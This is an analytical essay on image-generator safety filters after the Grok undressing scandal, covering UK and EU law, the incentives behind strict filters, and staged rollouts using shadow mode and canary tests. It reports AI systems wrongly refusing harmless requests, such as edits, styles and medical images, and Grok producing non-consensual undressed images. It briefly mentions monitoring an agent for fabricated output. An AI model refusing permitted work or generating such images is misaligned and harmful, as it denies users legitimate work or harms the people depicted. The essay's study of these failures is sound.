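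In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026), Mike Masnick, editor of the technology site Techdirt, argues that it is, though he has no sympathy for Grok's undressing of people. For comparison, he points to an older Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images, which the state's supreme court upheld in 2020. That law covered only intentional sharing without consent and had seven exemptions, including ones for medical treatment, education and commercial or artistic work. Exemptions like these give a company less reason to block a surgeon's request along with an abuser's.

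Britain's Parliament made it a crime in 2025 to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to, but the government brought the offence into force only after the Grok scandal, as Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) reports. It applies from February 6, 2026, and carries a potentially unlimited fine. The Crime and Policing Act then added the ban on nudification tools, which covers both companies and individuals. The Act takes effect on June 29, 2026, according to Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026).

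The UK government describes the banned product as a tool that "can generate or facilitate the generation of" fake intimate images. Read literally, that could include a general-purpose generator whose filter lets some of these images through, although lawyers describe the offence as aimed at purpose-built tools. Under the Act, executives can also face prison or a fine if the communications regulator, Ofcom, orders them to remove such images and they fail to do so without a reasonable excuse, but they face no such risk for removing too many. Some chatbots still fall outside the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on online content, but ministers can now extend it to them, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026).

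The European rule does more to protect harmless images. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a provider breaks the law if its system is intended to make the banned images, or if the system foreseeably and reproducibly makes them and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The law firm Paul Weiss advises providers of general-purpose systems to use classifiers on both prompts and images.

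Under the regulation's introduction, the ban on intimate images doesn't cover cartoonish bodies, nude art without identifiable people, clothes try-on apps that expose no intimate parts, or medical simulations with the patient's consent. The ban also excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed adults that show no intimate parts or sexual activity, so many of Grok's bikini edits would have been outside it. These exclusions let a company allow such images but don't require it to. Safeguards count as adequate only if they match the state of the art, so a company with a looser filter than its rivals may find it harder to prove that its safeguards are adequate, even if its filter reflects better judgement.

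Enforcement may be uneven. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. This should matter less for the largest generators because, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the EU's AI Office is solely responsible for systems that providers build on their own general-purpose models.

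Broader European law does give users some protection from wrongful moderation. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to consider freedom of expression when they enforce their rules, to give reasons for removals and to handle complaints. Platforms that ignore these duties could face fines of up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover. Britain's Online Safety Act also requires platforms to consider freedom of expression. But these duties mainly protect what users post, and when an image generator refuses a request, there is no removed post to restore.

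### What pushes filters back

The clearest public case of a company deliberately loosening its restrictions came in March 2025, when OpenAI added GPT-4o's image generator to ChatGPT. Jang described a move from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to rules aimed at preventing real-world harm.

Some of the changes corrected what look like false positives. The earlier model lacked clear guidelines and had refused to make a person in a picture heavier or to make someone's eyes look more Asian, which implied that there was something offensive about being heavy or Asian. Other changes were to the policy itself. OpenAI had restricted pictures of public figures but now allowed them unless the person joined an opt-out list. It stopped banning swastikas outright because they have educational and cultural uses, and said it was working on better ways to detect harmful ones. It chose stronger protections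 for people under 18.

Jang credited the looser rules to OpenAI's experience with earlier launches and to "more precise technical levers". The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggested that OpenAI may also have been responding to xAI's Grok 3, which placed almost no restrictions on images, and to American politicians pressing AI companies to be "less woke".

Both accounts could be true. A permissive rival gives blocked users somewhere to go, so more of the harm from a wrongful block falls on the company, and a more accurate filter makes such blocks easier to reduce. The Decoder's case rests on timing and context, while Jang had an obvious interest in presenting the change as principled. Neither gives figures for wrongful blocks before and after the change, so Jang's essay establishes that OpenAI meant to loosen its filters but not how far it succeeded. ChatGPT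 still sometimes refused requests for the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, although OpenAI's rules allowed studio styles.

Competition can also push a company to loosen its filters too far. Grok's permissiveness attracted users, and in January 2026 it led to the worst failure of any major generator. OpenAI again used an opt-out approach for copyrighted characters in Sora 2 and began backing away from it within days.

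Complaints from paying users have less influence unless many people complain at once. The few who cancel over a wrongful block are hard to distinguish from those who cancel for other reasons.

Refusals normally get little publicity, but a charge of political censorship draws attention to them. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that told agencies to buy only language models that met standards of accuracy and ideological neutrality. Its examples included a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures, and another that refused to produce pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for other races. A supplier that breaks contract terms based on these standards can lose the contract, so an unjustified refusal of this kind can cost it money. The order came four months after OpenAI's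 change and can't have caused it. It also does nothing about refusals that no political party objects to, such as refusing to draw a boxer's cut eyebrow or a textbook illustration.

A company can use a better classifier to loosen its filter, keeping recall steady while blocking less, or to catch more harmful images without adding wrongful blocks. OpenAI used its new classifier for child abuse images mainly to reduce flags. Cost may partly explain that choice. When staff must review flagged images, the company pays for every wrongful flag, but it has no review cost when a filter simply refuses to produce a drawing.

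### Bias, caution or haste

A filter can be too strict for reasons other than lopsided incentives. A company may not yet know how much abuse to expect, and if a miss could do severe and permanent harm, it is sensible to be strict until the company knows more. Or its engineers may have had only an afternoon to respond to bad press, so they blocked a list of words.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
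|---|---|
| Biased incentives | Strictness follows publicity more than harm, and lasts after the uncertainty has gone |
| Justified caution | The strictest rules cover the worst harms, and the company measures wrongful blocks and loosens as it learns |
| Haste | The rule is crude and easy to evade, and the company repairs it once engineers have time |

Microsoft's changes to Copilot in March 2024 seem hasty. Users could get around a block by rephrasing the request, so the changes helped neither safety nor Microsoft's reputation. The "Disney" ban, which Microsoft dropped within days, seems similar. Google's pause on generating pictures of people in Gemini seems more cautious, since the company admitted the fault, promised tests and brought the feature back in stages. OpenAI's 2025 age classifier also seems cautious, because the company accepted mistaking some adults for minors to protect children.

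Google Photos is the strongest case for biased incentives. Its 2015 block on the gorilla label was still there in 2023, when Google's own Lens tool could find matching pictures of gorillas, and neither haste nor uncertainty explains that well. But a lasting block may reflect a sincere judgement about harm. Margaret Mitchell had left Google by then and had no need to protect its reputation, and she still thought the possible insult outweighed the label's usefulness.

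The explanations can also apply one after another. Engineers may ban a word in haste, managers may keep the ban for a month out of caution, and after that it may survive because nobody gains by removing it. How long a rule lasts is therefore more informative than how crude it was on the first day.

Internal records would be the best evidence of whether a company acted out of caution or bias. A cautious company should have estimated wrongful blocks around the time of the change and set a date to review the change. If it had the estimate, saw that the blocks did more harm than they prevented, and kept the rule because of possible headlines, that would be strong evidence of bias. It would also help to know whether the staff who set thresholds are held accountable for wrongful blocks as well as misses. Lawsuits and official investigations might reveal some of this, but most will concern misses,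 so lawyers will have little reason to ask about wrongful blocks.

Outsiders can test whether legal pressure causes wrongful blocks by comparing places with different laws. Minnesota's ban was in force for two months and did not apply in neighbouring Wisconsin. A tester could have sent the same harmless requests, including swimwear edits and surgical simulations, from both states from July to November. If wrongful blocks had risen only in Minnesota in August and fallen again after October 2, fear of liability would be the likely cause. The European ban allows a similar comparison with countries outside the EU, if someone recorded a baseline before December 2. A company that uses one filter worldwide would show no difference between places, so finding none wouldn't rule out legal pressure.

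## Responding to a failure and releasing changes in stages

A company is less likely to keep a hasty ban for years if, on the day it introduces the ban, it decides how the ban will end. The procedure has five steps.

1. Stop the specific capability that failed.
2. Give each emergency rule an owner, an expiry date and a test for removing it.
3. Run the permanent filter in shadow mode, which means logging its decisions on requests without enforcing them. Include harmless sports, medical and art requests.
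4. Try the filter on a small share of users first, with limits on both kinds of error that will stop the release. Engineers call this a canary release.
5. Widen the release, keep reviewing the filter and publish both error rates.

Suppose a newspaper reports that people are using an image generator's editing tool to undress strangers in photos. The provider's policy forbids this but allows swimwear adverts, surgical illustrations and painted nudes.

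### Stopping what failed

In this invented example, the provider receives a million requests a day. About 50,000 of them are to edit a photo of a person, and 500 of those are abusive and get past the current filter.

| Response | Abusive edits still let through | Harmless requests newly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Lower every threshold | 200 | 25,000 |
| Close the editor for all photos of people | 0 | 49,500 |
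| Refuse only edits that remove or shrink clothing | 20 | 3,000 |

Lowering every threshold blocks textbook drawings and pictures of boxers that have nothing to do with the photo editor, and still leaves 200 people a day exposed. Closing the editor blocks even more harmless requests but ends the abuse at once. The clothing rule best balances stopping abuse with allowing harmless requests, but engineers need time to write it. The provider should close the editor on Monday and switch to the clothing rule as soon as it works.

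*Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for how AI companies should handle dangerous failures, lists many possible responses, including blocking particular users, limiting how many prompts each person sends, removing a feature, forbidding a use and withdrawing the whole model. It favours targeted restrictions partly because they harm customers less, which makes a company more willing to act early. The proposal was written for far worse dangers than bad images, but its argument also applies to image generators.

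A targeted restriction has to cover every route to the capability. CNN (2026) reported, for example, that Grok's paywall left other free routes open. Before announcing a fix, the provider should try the same abusive edit through its website, app, API and every button that leads to the generator.

Meta chose the broader response after Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, and violent posts surged on its social networks. According to the Oversight Board, Meta lowered the thresholds for automatic removal under its policies on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement, and bullying. The change applied to posts from Israel and Gaza in every language.

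In November Meta's system removed an Instagram video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza, and automatically rejected the user's appeal. Meta restored the video behind a warning screen after the Oversight Board selected the case, and the board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision overturned the original removal. The board thought the lower threshold might have contributed to the mistake. But Meta had rejected the appeal because its classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules, so its system might have removed the video under the old threshold too.

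Meta did limit one of the side effects. Several removals can normally lead to a suspended account, but Meta withheld account penalties when its systems removed a video for matching one that staff had already judged to break its rules. An image provider can likewise refuse requests under an emergency rule without counting the refusals against anyone's account.

### Giving an emergency rule an end

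Meta intended its lower thresholds to be temporary, but by December 11, more than two months after the attack, it had not restored the original ones. A rule described only as temporary can easily last, because it continues unless someone decides to end it. With a written record like this one, someone has to decide whether to keep the rule.

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule | Refuse edits that remove or shrink clothing on a person in an uploaded photo |
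| Reason | People are undressing strangers with the photo editor |
| Owner | One named manager, who answers for wrongful blocks as well as misses |
| Expiry | 14 days, renewable only with a written reason and a new estimate of wrongful blocks |
| Test for removal | The permanent filter stops at least 98% of a set of known abusive edits and blocks fewer than 1% of harmless ones |

Whether a rule lapses on its expiry date should depend on the harm it prevents. A ban on the word "Disney" can lapse automatically, since little would go wrong if its owner forgot about it. The rule against undressing people should stay in force until someone approves its replacement, because otherwise the abuse could start again while the owner was away. If the owner misses the deadline, the matter should go to their superior.

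*Deployment Corrections* describes a hypothetical case in which a restriction ends properly. A company raises the number of prompts customers may send per hour, and people use the extra capacity for cyberattacks and political disruption. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers in critical work, such as emergency services. It then identifies the attackers, adds tracking and other restrictions to prevent a repeat, and lifts the limit several months later.

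### Shadow mode

While the emergency rule protects people, engineers can build the permanent filter and test it in shadow mode, where it doesn't block anything. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts shadow mode after tests on prepared material and before a canary release.

For the photo editor, the team would first run the prepared pairs of harmless and violating requests through the new filter, then add live requests. The team would learn most from requests that one filter allows and the other blocks. For example, if the new filter would block a swimming club's poster that the current rules allow, a person should check whether the block is a mistake.

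*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an example from outside image generation, a monitor that looks for signs of fabricated text in an AI agent's output. The monitor raised no false alarms in an offline test, but that test contained only four harmless cases. On its first run in shadow mode, one rule mistook star ratings repeated across about ten sources for fabricated text. The same false alarm would have come back every day. The developers fixed the rule the day it misfired, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without flagging anything.

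Those 26 days are good evidence that the fix removed the false alarm, but not that the monitor catches fabrications in live use, since it caught none. An image filter can look equally good in shadow mode if few violating requests arrive, so the team also has to keep sending it violating test requests.

When the emergency rule stops a request before the generator makes a picture, shadow mode can also test the new filter only on the prompt and the uploaded photo. To test the filter on finished pictures, the team can replay old harmless requests in a closed test system, where the generator makes the pictures but nobody outside the team receives them.

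OpenAI does something similar for chat. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it had the new model write a new final reply to past GPT-5.5 conversations, then labelled the replies automatically. From the results, OpenAI predicted that the share of replies breaking the rules on sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 percent. In a check on the older model, simulated rates typically differed from real ones by a factor of about 1.2. OpenAI left out conversations that included images and forecast only unsafe replies, but a provider could use the same method to forecast wrongful refusals of image requests.

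### A canary release with limits on both errors

Shadow mode can't show how people react to a block, such as whether they reword the request or give up. To learn that, the team has to give some users the new filter. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter for software engineers, describes giving a change to a small group, the canary, and comparing that group with everyone else, the control. If the canary does much worse, the team pauses the release and goes back to the previous version.

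In Google's example, a faulty version that fails 20 percent of its requests causes only 1 percent of all requests to fail if it serves 5 percent of traffic. Google also warns against giving everyone the new version and comparing results before and after. Such a comparison would be especially misleading after a scandal, when imitators and curious users change the mix of requests from day to day. A canary and a control group that run at the same time both receive the changed mix.

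In the photo editor example, the control group keeps the emergency rule, so going back never means returning to the filter that failed. Suppose the control filter wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of harmless requests, and the team wants to know if the new filter raises this to 1 percent. With the two rates as *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of labelled harmless requests needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

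The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, so if the filters are equally strict, the test will report a difference about one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, so a real doubling will show up four times in five. The calculation is

7.84 × (0.004975 + 0.0099) / 0.005² ≈ 4,700

With 4,700 harmless requests in each group, the expected number of wrongful blocks is about 24 in the control and 47 in the canary. Detecting a smaller rise, from 0.5 to 0.6 percent, would require about 86,000 requests in each group.

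The team has to label carefully only the requests that either filter blocked. It can count the requests that both filters allowed without reading them, because an allowed request can't be a wrongful block and nearly all allowed requests are harmless. If 0.5 percent of requests are violating and both filters catch about 90 percent of them, the team has roughly 115 blocked requests to label in total.

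A service that handles 10,000 requests a day and gives the new filter to 5 percent of its users would need nine to ten days to collect 4,700 requests. At 4 billion images a week, OpenAI could collect that many in about 12 minutes from a canary of one request in a thousand. It should still run the test for at least a week, because people ask for different pictures at school on Monday and at home on Saturday. The calculation assumes that requests are independent, so the team needs more than 4,700 if a few people send most of them.

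Sports, medical and art images need separate tests. If 2 percent of requests are medical, a canary needs 235,000 requests to include 4,700 medical ones. A provider with too little traffic for that will have to rely mainly on the prepared medical requests it used in shadow mode.

Misses are much harder to measure. To detect a fall in recall from 90 to 85 percent with the same power and significance, each group needs about 680 violating requests. At a base rate of 0.5 percent, that means around 136,000 requests of all kinds, and someone has to find the misses among them by sampling the allowed requests. The provider therefore can't wait for statistics before it acts on a severe miss. It might set these limits in advance:

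| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| One confirmed fake nude of a real person, or one sexual image of a child, that the control filter would have stopped | Go back at once |
| A significantly higher rate of wrongful blocks than the control after 4,700 harmless requests per group | Go back and find the cause |
| More than 5% of prepared sports, medical or art requests blocked | Pause |
| A significant fall in recall | Go back |

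The team should decide before the test when it will check the wrongful blocks. If it checks ten times during the test and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises from one in twenty to almost one in five. Each user should stay in one group throughout. Otherwise, someone blocked by the new filter can retry until the old filter handles the request, and the results will mix the two filters.

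### Widening the release and publishing the results

If the canary stays within its limits, the provider might raise its share from 1 percent of users to 5, 25 and then 100, pausing at each size to check the results. Once everyone has the permanent filter, the owner has to delete the emergency rule, or it will keep blocking harmless requests that the new filter would allow.

Reviews have to continue after that. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) points out that a classifier applies a policy fixed during its training, which may differ from the provider's. The requests it receives also change as people find new uses and attackers adapt. A filter that passed every test in March may therefore make more mistakes by September, even if nobody has changed it.

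OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports both kinds of error for its video generator. The last column below converts OpenAI's figures for the share of harmless videos that its output checks allowed.

| Category | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 3.8% |
| Sexual content, with a likeness | 98.4% | 2.4% |
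| Self-harm | 99.7% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 3.0% |
| Political persuasion | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 0.9% |

These results come from thousands of adversarial prompts, not ordinary use, but anyone comparing this filter with a later version on the same prompts could see whether the later one is safer but blocks more harmless videos. Readers can't make that comparison from OpenAI's 2026 image cards.

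In the Al-Shifa decision, the Oversight Board repeated its request that Meta publish how many posts it removes automatically under each policy and how many of those removals people later reverse. The Board considered this especially important when a company has lowered its thresholds. An image provider could report the same numbers for its emergency rules, along with sampled error rates.

### Releasing a new capability in stages

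A provider can avoid some emergencies by limiting a capability at launch. In spring 2022, OpenAI gave 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users access to its image generator DALL-E 2, then added up to 1,000 people a week. Over a million joined during the beta that followed. In late September, OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) announced that anyone could sign up. By then, people were making more than 2 million images a day.

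Releasing DALL·E 2 to a small group first made it practical for people to check the filter's flags. In *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, Jang (2022) reported that early users had made over 3 million images and that OpenAI's system had flagged fewer than 0.05 percent of those they downloaded or shared publicly, or at most about 1,500 images. Human reviewers confirmed only about 30 percent of the flagged images as violations. If OpenAI had closed accounts based on the flags alone, more than half of the closures might have been mistakes.

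During the preview, OpenAI also rejected uploaded photos with realistic faces, to prevent deceptive pictures of real people. It began accepting them on September 19, nine days before it dropped the waiting list. In its letter to users, which Nono.MA's *Editing photos with faces on DALL·E is back* (2022) reproduces, OpenAI mentioned people who missed editing family photos and a reconstructive surgeon who had used DALL-E to help patients picture their results.

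OpenAI said it had made its filters better at rejecting sexual, political and violent requests "while also working to reduce false flags". It gave no figures for either, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the filters were ready. OpenAI still banned uploading photos of people without their consent, but PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022) noted that it was unclear how the company would enforce the ban.

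OpenAI again started strictly when it launched GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025. It banned edits to realistic photos of children but let users create realistic pictures of children from text alone, subject to its other rules. This put the strictest limit where a real child could be harmed. OpenAI promised to evaluate whether it could safely allow such edits later, but set no date or test. Its September 2026 card for Images 2.5 doesn't mention the ban, so readers can't tell from it whether the ban still applies.

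In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI described a similar approach for chat as "starting conservatively and improving based on what we learn". The new cybersecurity safeguards on its most capable model, Sol, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones. OpenAI acknowledged that this could hinder harmless users, and it let them retry a prompt on a less capable model. It did not report how many harmless requests the safeguards blocked.

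An image provider could copy the retry option in some cases. If a filter refuses to make a photorealistic image of surgery, a simpler model might still make a good line drawing for a surgical textbook. This works when the danger comes from realism or fine detail, but not for requests to undress a stranger, because even a crude fake nude can humiliate the person in it.

A small initial release can still run into trouble. OpenAI launched Sora 2 by invitation, barred uploads of videos and of photos showing realistic people, and required people's consent before others could use their likeness. Those limits did little to stop copyrighted characters from filling the app within days.

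It is also unclear whether staging makes filters swing less between too loose and too strict. Davidovich and Chamley, in *Canary analysis*, report that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. But this is the company's own estimate and concerns software failures, which monitoring can often detect within minutes. Wrongful blocks are harder to detect because someone has to read the request to tell them from correct ones.

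OpenAI's gradual launches and Google's staged return of images of people in Gemini don't show whether staging makes filters steadier, because neither company published a comparison with a sudden release. A better test would follow many filter changes at several companies, some staged and some not, and count the wrongful blocks and misses for months after each. There seems to be no published study of that kind. The case for staging therefore rests on limiting the damage from each mistake.

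### Alternatives to a block

A generator can offer a safer version of the requested picture, as Images 2.0 does in thinking mode, but the provider should tell the user what changed. If someone asks for a boxer with a cut eyebrow and gets one with no injuries, a note that the system left out the cut lets the user object and lets the provider count the change as a possible mistake.

A warning may be enough for gruesome pictures. The Oversight Board favoured a warning screen for the Al-Shifa video because it let adults decide whether to look. A generator could likewise blur a bloody picture until the user chooses to see it. However, warnings protect only viewers, not a person shown in a fake nude.

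Clearer refusal messages would help people fix harmless requests. In *The safety checks are a bit too strict*, a thread on Google's forum, a developer who wanted four views of a clothed character reported that Gemini returned only the code "IMAGE_OTHER". The developer's own error-analysis tool classified this as a general safety block, but the code didn't indicate what to change. The OpenAI error in *API Issue* was more useful because it included the stage, the category and where to report a mistake.

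The main argument against detailed messages is that abusers can learn from them too. If a message names the exact word or score that triggered a block, someone can change the prompt until it passes. Naming only the category reveals less, and an illustrator can still learn from it that the filter misclassified a breast examination as sexual content.

An appeal does little good if the same classifier decides it, as happened with the Al-Shifa video. A second, more capable model could review a blocked picture within seconds, and a person could review disputes that affect someone's account. Most people won't wait a day for one picture, but a successful appeal can still help later users if the company uses it to correct the filter.

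Access can also depend on the user. According to the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI further restricts sexual content and gore for ChatGPT users it believes may be under 18, and reserves its most sensitive cybersecurity and biological capabilities for "trusted defenders". An image provider could similarly let verified hospitals make realistic surgical pictures while keeping its general filter strict. *Deployment Corrections* notes that approved users can also keep their access when a provider closes a feature to everyone else in an emergency.

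These arrangements have drawbacks. A nursing student or a self-employed illustrator may have no institution to vouch for them, and checking identities means collecting private information. Age estimation can also wrongly classify an adult as a teenager. A person's profession doesn't prove good intentions, so a surgeon who has access should still need the patient's consent.

Grok's paywall was a poor form of tiered access because it selected people by whether they paid. The best argument for it was that payment details might make abusers easier to identify. In Nolan's *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (2026), Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, called the paywall a "blunt instrument". He said people could give false details or use temporary payment methods, and that identifying an offender afterwards would not stop the model from making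 the image.

Ashley St. Clair, whom users had targeted with explicit fakes, told Nolan that many of the accounts responsible were already verified. The British prime minister's spokesperson said the paywall turned creating unlawful images into "a premium service". Refuge, a British charity that supports victims of domestic abuse, called it "the monetisation of abuse" but accepted that it might slightly reduce the number of images and make users easier to trace. On that evidence, the paywall was better than nothing for a day or two but no substitute for refusing the edits.

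### People who never agreed to the test

The main objection to testing filters on the public is that the people most at risk, unlike patients in a medical trial, have not agreed to take part. In a canary release, the provider assigns some users to the new filter. If the filter misses an abusive edit, the victim is the person in the photo, who may never have heard of the generator.

Keeping the canary small only partly addresses this. Suppose the new filter has a flaw that would let through 100 abusive edits a week if the filter were released to everyone. A 1 percent canary would let through about one. That is far better than a full release, which would also be an experiment, but a larger one with no control group. Even so, that one edit would harm the person pictured, and abusers who share tips or open several accounts could find the weaker filter and increase the number.

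For harms like these, the provider should start with a strict filter and loosen it in stages. When the photo editor fails, the provider applies the emergency rule to everyone at once, because keeping a control group on the old filter would leave some people unprotected to measure the difference. Testing a looser rule in shadow mode adds no risk, since the strict rule still makes every decision. The team can then test real edits on photos of adult volunteers who have consented, much as Sora 2 required people to opt in before others could use their likeness.

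The provider can then reopen uses gradually, starting with those where a mistake would do the least damage. It might first allow changes to the background of a photo, then to hairstyles, and only later let people try on clothes in photos of themselves. The provider needs to run a separate canary for each step, with the stricter rule as the control. Sexual edits of strangers and of children stay forbidden throughout.

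Someone may reasonably think that even one victim is too many. On that view, the provider should allow edits only when the person in the photo has confirmed their consent, and accept that users won't be able to edit many family albums and group portraits. The objection is much weaker when the image shows no real person. If the failure was an image of SpongeBob flying a plane towards two towers, the provider can keep the old filter for most users while it tests a tighter one on a few.
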